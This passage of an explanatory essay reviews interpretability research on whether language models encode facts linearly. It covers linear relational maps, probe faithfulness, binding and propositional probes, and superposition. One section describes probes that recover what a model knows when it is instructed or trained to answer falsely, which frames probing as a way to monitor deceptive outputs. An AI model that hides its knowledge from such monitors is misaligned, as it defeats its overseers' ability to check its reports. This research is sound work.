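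We can now build the map with these two as reference subjects. The slope of g is 2 − 3z²/2, which equals 0.5 at both 1 and −1, so both Jacobians halve each entry, and so does W. The constant b is the average of F(s) − Js, which is (4, 0) for Davis and (2, 2) for Stevens, so b = (3, 1). We test the map on Jimi Hendrix, at (−0.8, 0.8), who was not used in the fit.

| Subject | Model's final state | Map with β = 1 | Map with β = 3 |
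|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | (4.5, −0.5) trumpet | (3.5, 0.5) trumpet | (4.5, −0.5) trumpet |
| Cat Stevens | (1.5, 2.5) guitar | (2.5, 1.5) trumpet | (1.5, 2.5) guitar |
| Jimi Hendrix | (1.66, 2.34) guitar | (2.6, 1.4) trumpet | (1.8, 2.2) guitar |

With β = 1, the map answers "trumpet" for every subject. The constant b puts "trumpet" two points ahead, and Stevens's state shifts the balance towards "guitar" by only β points, so β has to exceed 2 before his answer changes. For Hendrix, it has to exceed 2.5. The map underestimates the effect of the subject's state because its slope is an average over two reference subjects that both lie where the curve is flat. That average leaves out the steep stretch between them, which separates trumpeters from guitarists.

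Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, describe the same problem in general terms. They also apply β inside the constant, so that their map becomes

average of F(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

They call the part on the left the anchor. It is the same for every subject, and when β is 1 it tends to dominate, so the map returns much the same object regardless of the subject. Hernandez and colleagues leave b unscaled, which shifts all predictions by a fixed vector relative to this version. The two versions are identical in the example above because the reference states average to zero.

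Real relations are less extreme than the example. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own. In GPT-J, average faithfulness across relations was 0.17 with β at 0, where the map ignores the subject. It rose to 0.43 with β at 1 and 0.59 with β at 2.25, the value that Hernandez and colleagues then used for every relation. Raising β from 1 to 2.25 therefore accounts for 16 percentage points of the apparent linearity.

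### Forty-seven relations

Hernandez and colleagues used a test set of 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Twenty-six relations are factual, such as a person's mother or a country's currency. The others cover common sense (the colour of a fruit), word forms (the past tense of a verb) and social stereotypes (the gender associated with an occupation). For each model, they kept only the facts the model completed correctly, which left 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples for GPT-J. They repeated each measurement 24 times with different reference subjects.

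Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. It also beat four simpler methods in every category:

- decoding s directly with the output matrix
- adding a constant to s without multiplying by a matrix
- fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples
- applying the LRE to the subject's initial token vector

Regression's poor performance is weak evidence about trained probes in general, because eight pairs of vectors are far too few to determine a matrix with millions of entries. Each of the eight Jacobians, by contrast, gives a slope for every entry. Researchers have since trained probes on far more data to predict output embeddings.

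A second measure, causality, tests whether the model depends on what the map reads. To make GPT-J believe that Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues take the difference between the final states for "guitar" and "trumpet", run it backwards through W, and add the result to the activation at "Davis". The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. Running the difference backwards requires an approximate inverse that keeps only the directions W stretches most, because the exact inverse would magnify noise in the others. These results are for GPT-J:

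| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country, largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country, capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete, sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Person, instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Star, constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company, headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person, mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
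| Person, father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company, CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Edits usually succeeded more often than readings, with average success rates of 0.81 and 0.59. For capitals, sports and similar relations, edits worked about as well as replacing Davis's activation outright with Stevens's, which is the best such an edit could do. The map therefore captures something the model uses, at least for relations near the top of the table.

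Scores were lowest on company CEOs, where no linear method got above 6% at any layer, although GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly when prompted. Even these low figures overstate accuracy, since a prediction counts as a match if its first token is right. These failures limit the linear map's value as a replacement for a list of candidate answers. The map reads sports well, which are easy to list, but it hardly works for parents and chief executives, for whom a list would be long and hard to compile.

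Where the map works, it can recover facts that the model fails to output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time. GPT-J completed only 2% of them correctly. An LRE applied to the last mention of the subject gave the true object as its top token 54% of the time and among its top three 71% of the time. GPT-J answers all of these questions correctly without the repeated falsehoods, so the map recovers knowledge that GPT-J can output in other contexts but usually doesn't in this one.

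### Why some relations are more linear than others

The ranking of relations is similar in other models. GPT-J's faithfulness scores have a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of GPT-2-XL and 0.71 with those of LLaMA-13B. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the lowest scores have people or companies as answers, and suggested that such large sets of answers may not fit into a linear code at a single layer.

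The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because each of the 76 verbs has its own past tense and the map still gets 95% of them right. Past tenses follow a pattern that eight examples can reveal, but knowing who eight people's fathers are doesn't help identify a ninth person's father. A linear map can succeed on arbitrary facts only if the model already encodes each answer in the subject's activation in a consistent format.

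Rohweder and colleagues tested an explanation along these lines on OLMo-3-7B. They first reproduced the spread in faithfulness, which was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. The capital figure is less reliable because the dataset has only 24 countries, of which the map got 21, and 16 of the 24 had also served as examples in the prompt or as reference subjects. The GPT-J score of 0.88 is similar, but it comes from the same 24 countries.

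They then tried to predict these scores with a readout that contains no information about the relation. Their *entity lens* starts from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a name in place of the braces. It takes the average Jacobian over other entities of the same type, applies it to the subject's state and decodes the result into tokens:

plain version: average of Jᵢs

contrastive version: average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

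The contrastive version highlights what distinguishes the subject from its peers, so Russia might yield "vodka" and "Kremlin" where the plain version could yield "Europe". For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues recorded the rank of the model's answer among the lens's tokens. The median rank was about 7 for a country's capital and about 5,100 for a person's father.

Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens's score had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with faithfulness. The lens's input never includes "the capital of" or any capital, so this correlation suggests that a relation is linearly readable when the subject alone evokes the answer. The model's free writing about each entity supports this interpretation, since objects it mentioned more often also tended to appear more often among the lens's top five tokens.

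It is less clear how well this holds in other models. In six of them, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and in Qwen3-8B, decoding s with the output matrix predicted faithfulness better than the lens did (0.79 against 0.66). The result also depends on the prompt. Adding a line break before the name raised the lens's correlation in Qwen3-8B from 0.34 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β for each LRE on the same subjects they scored, which biases the faithfulness figures somewhat upward.

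The linear map is more faithful than the lens predicts for relations with few possible answers, and less faithful for relations with nearly unique answers. The gender of a first name lies 29 percentage points above the trend, because a map that chooses between two options can be right without the name being "known for" its gender. Universities lie 26 points above it, but for a worse reason. The model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so for them the map only had to match that word. Fathers lie 38 points below the trend, mothers 30 and CEOs 26. Controlling for the average number of subjects per answer raised the correlation slightly, to 0.757, so the lens score isn't just a proxy for that number.

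To test which part of the map carries the relation, Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and combined the anchor from the capital map with the subject term (βWs) from the largest-city map. This hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original capital map, while the anchor alone gave none. To a large extent, then, the anchor determines which relation is read and the subject term supplies information about the country. The separation is imperfect, since the reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

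#### Frequency in the training data

Some subjects evoke their objects more readily than others, possibly because the two appeared together more often in the training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence for two OLMo models, and used document counts for GPT-J. They fitted LREs at eight points during OLMo's training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

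The average number of subject-object co-occurrences in a relation correlated with causality at r = 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, the point in training at which they reached that count made little difference. Merullo and colleagues preferred causality to faithfulness because a model early in training often predicts the same token for every input, which a linear map can easily match.

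The choice of measure may explain why frequency looks weaker elsewhere. Rohweder and colleagues used faithfulness and document counts for OLMo-3-7B and found a rank correlation of only 0.46 for co-occurrence and 0.57 for object frequency alone, both lower than the correlation for the lens. The evidence from individual facts is also mixed. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to estimate frequencies from LRE scores in relations it had not seen. Its estimates of object frequency were within a factor of ten of the true value about 70% of the time, but for co-occurrence, which had the strongest correlation across relations, it barely beat guessing the average.

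Comparing relations also mixes the effect of frequency with other differences between countries and film actors. Comparing countries within the capital experiment reduces this problem. Of its 22 countries, nine came from the original dataset and 13 were additions that are rarer in text. The map gave the correct capital for seven of the nine but only five of the 13. The samples are small, but the difference is consistent with the frequency explanation.

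#### Specific and generic relations

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, emphasise properties of the relation instead. Unlike an LRE, their probes classify which of 16 relations the text expresses, using the separate contributions of the model's attention heads at the position just before the model writes the object. With five training examples per relation, probes on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of".

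Precision was lower for relations that have many distinct objects in the database Wikidata, and for relations whose subjects and objects tend to be connected in other ways too. For instance, a country has a capital and also contains it. Popovič and Färber suggest that the model may represent several such connections at once in overlapping directions (superposition), which would make them hard to separate linearly. They add that their evidence is correlational and can't settle which explanation is right.

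"Constellation" is the easiest relation for the probes to identify, yet LREs recover the constellation itself for fewer than half of the stars in both GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B. A model can represent the relation clearly while encoding the constellation's name in a form that a linear map can't read.

The explanations are compatible. Frequent co-occurrence could make an object prominent in the subject's activation, and the entity lens measures this prominence. The number of possible answers would then determine how precise a map has to be to pick the right one. Nobody has yet separated these effects, for example by training models on the same facts at controlled frequencies and with answer sets of different sizes.

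### When equivalent models share a linear map

Two models can produce identical text and still differ internally. A relation might then be linear in one and nonlinear in the other, and a failed LRE would reflect an accident of training rather than what the model has learned. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, the relation must be linear in both models or in neither.

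Two functions can describe a language model. One turns a text x into its final activation f(x), and the other turns a token y into its output vector g(y). The probability that y comes next after x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many pairs of functions give the same probabilities. For example, multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix M and every g(y) by the transpose of M's inverse leaves every dot product unchanged.

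In their definition, a model represents a query q linearly if there is one matrix A and one vector a such that, for every text s,

f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + a

at least within the subspace that matters for the answers under study. The final activation after "Miles Davis plays the" would then follow from the final activation after "Miles Davis" alone. Suppose this holds, and take a second model whose activations are f′ = Mf. Then

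f′(s followed by q) = M(A f(s) + a) = (MAM⁻¹) f′(s) + Ma

which is again a matrix times the subject's activation plus a constant. The second model is linear for the same query, just with a different matrix.

The full theorem also covers models whose activations differ in length or have components that never affect the output. Such components can vary freely without changing the probabilities, so the theorem requires the linear relationship to lie entirely in the parts that do affect the output. Under that condition, either all models with the same next-token probabilities represent the query linearly or none of them do, which makes linearity a property of the learned distribution.

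The theorem applies less widely than this might suggest. It assumes that two models share a vocabulary and assign exactly the same probability to every possible text, which real training runs don't produce. It also covers only maps from final-layer activations to final-layer activations, whereas an LRE starts from a middle layer, and two models with the same output could assemble a fact at different depths. Most importantly, the theorem shows only that such models share any linear relations they have. It does not show that any relation is linear, and Marconato and colleagues leave open how linearity arises.

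Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the definition in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. They gave a model a sentence together with a question, such as which tense the sentence is in, and recorded the probabilities of the permitted answers. Then they trained a linear classifier to reproduce these probabilities from the activation for the sentence alone. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Matching the probabilities is a stricter test than faithfulness, which only requires the same top answer.

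The questions were about the language, tense, subjectivity and truth of sentences, and each had a short fixed list of answers, so the results don't transfer directly to facts about people or companies. For tense, the mismatch was only about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B, although the classifier usually matched the top answer in both models. For language, agreement with the model's top answers reached an F1 score of 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. So linearity varies between models even for the same question. This is consistent with the theorem because these models assign different probabilities.

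Performance also varied across layers. In Llama, classifiers for language and tense did well from the early layers on, while those for subjectivity and truth improved towards the middle. Rewording had uneven effects. Asking in Italian instead of English what language a sentence was in lowered agreement by 6.7 points in Llama. Replacing "true" and "false" with "valid" and "invalid" or "yes" and "no" made little difference in Llama but a substantial difference in Gemma, especially in its early layers. LREs for entity facts seem fairly robust to rewording, at least in the few cases Hernandez and colleagues tried. Four ways of asking GPT-J for a capital gave a faithfulness between 0.84 and 0.87.

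### A failed map and a missing fact

A linear map's failure on a fact does not show that the model lacks that fact. Faithfulness measures how often the map's answer matches the model's, whether or not the model is right. Hernandez and colleagues kept only facts that the model had completed correctly, so every failure in their experiments was on a fact the model had. The CEO map failed on 94% of the companies, but GPT-J had named the right CEO for all of them.

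The same gap appears for the 22 countries, even though the relation between country and capital counts as highly linear. OLMo-3-7B can name both the capital and the largest city of each, but the LRE recovers only 12 of the capitals. Its errors include repeating the country's name for Kazakhstan and returning Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. Merullo and colleagues report a similar gap for stars, where OLMo-7B names the right constellation 84% of the time but edits based on the LRE succeed only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations appear together about 21 times on average in its training data, which is evidently enough for the model to learn many of them without forming a good linear map.

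When an LRE fails on a question that the model answers, there are two main possible explanations. The model may compute the answer in a way that no linear map can imitate, or a good linear map may exist that the fitting method missed. The effect of β already shows that fit matters. In a clearer case, Valer and colleagues found that LREs failed on most of their questions, while their trained classifier found linear structure in the same models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the LREs used few examples and needed a different prompt, which in two cases biased the model towards particular answers. But it still shows that a failed LRE is weak evidence against linearity.

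For company CEOs, nonlinear computation is the better explanation so far. The failure persists across layers, choices of reference subjects, and a different fitting method. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted maps on three quarters of the known pairs in each relation, using ridge regression, which keeps the weights small. They measured how much closer in direction the map brought the subject's vector to the object's. The score was 0.62 for a company's CEO and 0.94 for a landmark's country. This measure correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90 across 28 relations and four models. But a few hundred companies are too few to determine a map between vectors with thousands of entries, so a better linear map for CEOs remains possible.

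A reading can also fail because the subject's name has another meaning. Rohweder and colleagues found that for Rolf Thommessen, listed in the dataset as an actor, the entity lens ranked "whistlebl" highest. They trace this to a law firm called Thommessen that is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave "machining" and "manufacturing", apparently because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. In such cases the activation may describe the wrong thing, and a poor reading is no evidence about how the model represents occupations or constellations.

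A successful map also does not reliably show that the model knows a fact. Merullo and colleagues found that examples the model gets wrong work as well for building an LRE as examples it gets right. At one stage of training, edits to the country a dish comes from succeeded 65% of the time, while the model's accuracy on that relation was 42%. Valer and colleagues predicted Llama's judgements of whether a sentence was subjective with an F1 score of 0.88, although those judgements were no better than always choosing the more common label.

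Lu and colleagues asked four models about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations, where the right response was to decline. Models invented answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, when asked for the country of the fictitious Tedoso Hall, a model replied "United States". Lu and colleagues suspect that a linear relation makes it easy to produce a plausible object for any subject, though they have not tested this by intervening on the activations. An LRE has the same weakness because it returns a top-scoring token for every vector it receives, including the activations of invented subjects.

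## Facts that are present but not linearly readable

An activation can fully determine a fact and still leave every linear probe unable to read it. The smallest example needs only two numbers.

### Four points that no line separates

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first, m, is 1 if a sentence pairs a city with its real country and 0 otherwise. The second, n, is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise.

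| Sentence | m | n | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Peru | 0 | 0 | no |
| Oslo is not in Peru | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Oslo is in Norway | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Oslo is not in Norway | 1 | 1 | no |

A sentence is true when exactly one of the entries is 1, a pattern known as exclusive-or, or XOR. A linear probe computes w₁m + w₂n + b, which would have to be positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. Going down the table, that means

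b < 0

w₂ + b > 0

w₁ + b > 0

w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first and last conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, while adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No weights can satisfy both, so no linear probe classifies all four sentences correctly. A linear probe can classify three correctly. For example, m + n − 0.5 is positive whenever either entry is 1, so it is wrong only when both are 1. When the four cases are equally common, the best linear probe is therefore 75% accurate, which is the baseline for other probes.

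A third entry containing the product mn would solve the problem, because m + n − 2mn − 0.5 has the right sign in every row. A linear probe can therefore read the fact only if the network has already computed this product or something equivalent. The same problem affected the Othello probes for black and white pieces, since a piece's colour is an exclusive-or of who owns it and whose turn it is.

### Exclusive-ors that networks compute anyway

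Networks often compute such combinations across their many layers. For example, when an argument starts from "if P then Q", a second premise of "P" or "not Q" allows a valid conclusion, while "Q" or "not P" leads to one of two classic fallacies. Validity therefore depends on an exclusive-or of two features, which proposition the second premise concerns and whether it denies that proposition. In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), linear probes decoded both features and validity itself with near-perfect accuracy by layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 in Gemma-4-12B.

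Models have an obvious use for validity, but the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* makes the stronger claim that they linearly represent exclusive-ors with no apparent use. Its main experiment used statements about cities, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:" and half containing "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. After the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect each word separately, but the probe for the combination did not exceed 75% accuracy. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

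Others had less success. One commenter combined the two names with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model, and probes reached over 90% accuracy on each feature but no more than 75% on their exclusive-or. Another found that probes on the tiny model Pythia-70M beat 75% only in its last layer and at one point in training. A third suggested that the combinations are a side effect of interference. If two features rely on some of the same attention heads, the network will compute one slightly differently when the other is present, and in thousands of dimensions a small but systematic difference may be enough for a probe to detect.

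These extra directions can also mislead a probe. Write each feature as +1 or −1, and suppose the activation contains a, c and their product ac, all equally strong. We train a probe for a on data where c is always +1. In that data a and ac are identical, so logistic regression gives them equal weight, and the score is proportional to

a + ac = a(1 + c)

When c switches to −1, the score is zero for every value of a, and a probe that was perfect in training falls to chance. Real probes usually transfer better, likely because activations vary more along the directions of basic features than along the directions of their products, so training relies mostly on the basic features.

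### Which person has which job

For relational facts, the most important combinations are those that record which things go together. Representing these pairings is called the binding problem. If a text's representation were the sum of its word vectors, "Greg is a nurse and Alice is a lawyer" would have the same vector as "Greg is a lawyer and Alice is a nurse". Even a nonlinear probe could not tell them apart, because the sum doesn't record who has which job.

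To preserve the difference, the representation needs features that join a person to a job. Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 to multiply the vector for each role by the vector for whatever fills it. With two people and two jobs, this gives four entries:

| | Greg–nurse | Greg–lawyer | Alice–nurse | Alice–lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped sentence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

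A linear probe can now read Greg's job from a single entry, but covering a thousand names and a hundred jobs would take 100,000 such entries for this one relation.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested how well linear probes could identify who acted on whom in sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor", using three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. A probe trained on the same pair of nouns was 97.5% to 98.9% accurate at identifying, from activations at the end of the sentence, whether a given person was the one acting.

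The probes did much worse on a new noun pair. A probe at the person's own token reached only 59% to 64% accuracy, and one at the end of the sentence reached 28%, far below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the second result to the probing setup, because the below-chance accuracy appeared in every part of the activation they examined. The first result is consistent with probes learning particular combinations, such as "doctor, acting", instead of a general feature for the one who acts. But each probe had only two of the three noun pairs to generalise from. In the Qwen model, a probe limited to 16 random dimensions transferred better than one using the whole activation (71% against 59%), so overfitting probably played a part.

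### Propositional probes

A transformer doesn't have to squeeze a whole text into one vector, because it keeps an activation for every token. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, take advantage of this. Their starting point is an earlier finding that the activation at a name or an attribute is roughly a sum of two parts:

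activation = content vector + binding vector

The content vector identifies the word. The binding vector works like a tag, and "Greg" and "nurse" carry matching tags if Greg is the nurse.

Matching tags is another exclusive-or problem. With two possible tags, +1 and −1, the name and the job belong together when the tags are equal, so a linear probe that receives both activations side by side can't check the match. Multiplying the tags does work, since the product is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Propositional probes therefore combine linear probes with one multiplication:

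1. For each domain (names, countries, occupations and foods), a linear probe checks every token and returns one of the domain's values or "none". Its directions are differences of means from layer 20 of a 40-layer model.
2. For each country, occupation or food it finds, the method computes a binding score with every name in the text.
3. It attaches the attribute to the name with the highest score, which yields propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

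The binding score for activations x and y is xᵀMy, a weighted sum of products of their entries. Feng and colleagues derived M from the model's behaviour. They took a text about two people and moved the binding vectors to their midpoints, so that the model's answers about who lived where fell to chance. Then they measured which pairs of small changes, one to the names and one to the countries, would together restore the right answers. These joint effects form a matrix of second derivatives (a Hessian), and the 50 strongest of its 5,120 dimensions define the score.

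Swapping only those 50 dimensions between two names made the model swap their countries. This also worked in texts with three people, although the matrix came from texts with two. A method that learned a subspace from examples of successful swaps failed to swap the second and third person.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on template sentences about two people and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. Each text contains six propositions. The comparison method prompts the model with questions such as "What is the occupation of John?" and restricts its answers to the same lists of values. Overlap is the number of propositions in both the predicted and true sets, divided by the number in at least one of them.

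| Test | Probes: all six correct | Prompting: all six correct | Probes: overlap | Prompting: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

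On ordinary texts, prompting the model worked at least as well as probing it. Probes did better when an instruction or extra training corrupted the model's answers, much as Dingeto's readout was useful mainly for models that encode facts but leave them out of their answers. Gender stereotypes about occupations affected probing less than prompting, but still affected it, so some of the bias seems to enter when the model links people to jobs.

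These results depend on the binding score. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a score from a random subspace, overlap on the templates fell to 0.33. A method that finds every attribute but assigns half of them to the wrong person would be expected to score the same, because three correct propositions out of nine distinct ones make one third. On the Spanish stories, the linear probes were the weak point. The food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of texts.

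Composing propositions from names and countries makes the list of answers much shorter, since sixty of each require 120 directions but cover 3,600 possible propositions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier probing of propositions as far from open-ended and this approach as a partial remedy. The remedy is only partial because someone still has to list the countries, and because the type of attribute determines the relation, so the method would read "Greg was born in Italy" as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). With three people in the text, the binding score no longer clearly separated the second from the third. All these facts also come from the prompt, so the results don't show that the method could recover what a model learned in training, such as which instrument Miles Davis played.

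#### Where to look for the fact

Structured readouts also depend on which tokens they read. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) studied texts about beakers of coloured liquid. The researchers specified which tokens described each beaker, averaged the activations there and used a probe to choose among the beaker's possible final states. The final token of a text may not encode such states. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes on stories about objects in boxes and found no consistent representation of the overall state at the final token in Llama-3.1-70B. A more powerful probe at that position might also fail if the model works out a box's contents only when a question requires it.

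Sion (2026) reports a related difficulty in *Before the Choice*, from exploratory work in November 2026. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model had to choose between two routes through a small network of randomly labeled states. From the activation just before the answer, linear probes could read the chosen route with 97% to 100% accuracy and the difference in reward between the routes fairly well. But a probe that matched the same activation to the labels' input embeddings barely beat chance, even for states on the chosen route that were printed in the prompt.

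Sion then replaced the input embeddings with the activations the model computed while reading each label in the prompt. Accuracy for the first state on the chosen route rose to about 96%. One possible reason is that the final activation indicates where the label is in the prompt but doesn't contain the label itself. However, a control that received only the letter of the chosen route and the new label vectors reached up to 100% accuracy in some settings, so the label vectors may have supplied most of the answer. Sion tried many configurations on the same data and draws no firm conclusion from the improvement. The result does show that poorly chosen answer vectors can easily make it look as if the model lacks knowledge.

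### More concepts than dimensions

Even a single concept can be hard to read if it shares its dimensions with too many others. Superposition is the encoding of more concepts than an activation has dimensions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study its consequences under the linear representation hypothesis, according to which an activation y is a weighted sum of concept directions:

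y = Wz

Here z lists the strength of every concept, and each column of W is one concept's direction. If W has more columns than rows, infinitely many lists z produce the same y, so no linear map can recover z in general. In their terms, a concept can be linearly *represented* without being linearly *accessible*. Recovering z is still possible if it is sparse, meaning only a few concepts are active at a time.

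In a two-dimensional example, three concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and at most two are active at once. We train a difference-of-means probe to detect concept 1, using data that pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The mean activation is (1, 1) when concept 1 is active and (−1, 0) when it is not, so the probe's direction is (1, 1) − (−1, 0) = (2, 1). Putting the cutoff halfway between the means gives the score 2x + y − 0.5 for an activation (x, y).

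| Active concepts | Activation | Concept 1 active? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | (1, 1) | yes | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 (training) | (−1, 0) | no | −2.5 |
| 1 and 3 (new) | (0, −1) | yes | −1.5 |

The probe gets the new combination wrong. In the training data, concept 3 was a reliable sign that concept 1 was absent, and the probe's weights reflect that.

Sparse inference instead searches for nonnegative concept strengths, with at most two above zero, that reproduce the activation. For (0, −1), the only solution is concepts 1 and 3 at full strength. This requires knowing W, but no earlier examples of the combination.

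A different line would classify all three of these points correctly, so better training data would be enough here. Once strengths vary, no line may work at all. Let the question be whether concept 1 has a strength above 0.5:

- concept 1 at 0.6 with concept 2 at 1 gives (0.6, 1), so the answer is yes
- concept 1 at 0.6 with concept 3 at 1 gives (−0.4, −1), so the answer is yes
- concept 1 alone at 0.1 gives (0.1, 0), so the answer is no

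The third point is the midpoint of the other two, so any linear score there is the average of the scores at those two points and must be positive if both of those are. Sparse inference still recovers the right strengths in all three cases.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger version with 50 to 10,000 artificial concepts and tested on combinations withheld from training. Sparse inference with the true W was about 97% accurate on the question about concept 1. With up to 500 concepts, a method that learned W from the activations reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, the learned W became so inaccurate that the linear probe did better.

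They also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a set of concept directions and an encoder that estimates the concepts' strengths in a single pass. These did no better than probing the activations directly. In the conference abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this to the encoder and state that running a new search for each input helps, even with the autoencoder's own directions. Their revised paper reports that this search doesn't close the gap, because the learned directions are substantially wrong. Nobody knows the true directions in real language models, so the 97% is a theoretical ceiling. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some reason to think researchers could identify them. It proves that if concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any other efficient set of directions must sometimes use at least twice as many directions as the true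 set to describe an input.

#### How much this matters in practice

Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096, which is enough for the first but not the second. For N concepts with k active, the estimates come from

nonlinear: k ln(N/k)

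linear: (k²/ln k) ln(N/k)

Both formulas hold only up to unknown constant factors, which the estimates set to 1. They are also very sensitive to k, the number of concepts active at once. With ten active concepts instead of 100, the linear formula gives 500 dimensions, which would fit easily. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) likewise finds that linear decoding needs more neurons than nonlinear decoding, but that the number of linearly readable features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Whether superposition hides facts from probes therefore depends largely on k, which is unknown for real models.

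On activations from Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% accuracy across eight text classification tasks, against 95.8% for sparse inference with learned directions. But these tasks don't withhold any combinations of concepts from training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that does. So the failure of linear probes on new combinations has been clear only in artificial data.

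A shortage of dimensions also doesn't limit how many answers a probe can choose from. Place N answers at equal angles around a circle, and let (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ) be both the activation for answer i and the probe's weights for it. When answer i is correct, answer j scores

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

which is highest when j = i. Two dimensions are therefore enough for any number of answers, and researchers have found circles of this kind in language models for the days of the week and the months of the year.

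Answers on a circle become harder to tell apart as their number grows. The right answer scores 1, and the nearest wrong answer scores 0.87 with twelve answers but 0.99998 with a thousand, where a tiny amount of noise would change the result. Linear maps may do badly on company CEOs for a similar reason, but a long list of possible answers doesn't by itself make a fact unreadable. Questions about groups of answers are harder, because a probe that has to accept two opposite points on the circle and reject the two points midway between them runs into the exclusive-or problem again.

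### When the readout computes the fact itself

Many of these failures disappear with a more powerful probe, but the probe may then be computing the answer itself. A probe that can multiply m by n will distinguish true sentences about Oslo from false ones even if the network never combined the two. As Dawlah and colleagues note, high accuracy can reflect the power of a probe instead of the structure of the representation. With enough capacity and training data, a probe could also memorise which instrument goes with which name. Researchers use control tasks to check for this.

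Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020 to measure information relative to the readouts we allow. For a class V of readouts, the information that an activation h provides about an answer y is

I(V) = lowest loss in V without h − lowest loss in V with h

The loss is the average −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer. This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and the quantity Dai and colleagues call D(ℓ) if V contains only linear probes.

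The Oslo sentences show how much the choice of V matters. Without the activation, the best guess is 50% for true and 50% for false, a loss of one bit. Logistic regression on m and n can do no better than assigning 50% to every sentence, so the activation provides zero bits to linear readouts of this kind. (The 75% rule gets three sentences right, but its confident error on the fourth cancels any gain.) If we also allow the product mn, the activation provides the full bit.

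Processing can never increase the ordinary information an activation carries about a fact, but it can increase the information that a given class of readouts can extract. This happens when a network's layers make a fact more accessible. Under this definition, how much an activation reveals about a fact depends on the class of readouts we choose. To find out what the network has already computed, we need a restricted class. Someone who monitors a model for false answers can accept a stronger readout, as long as it works reliably on new texts.

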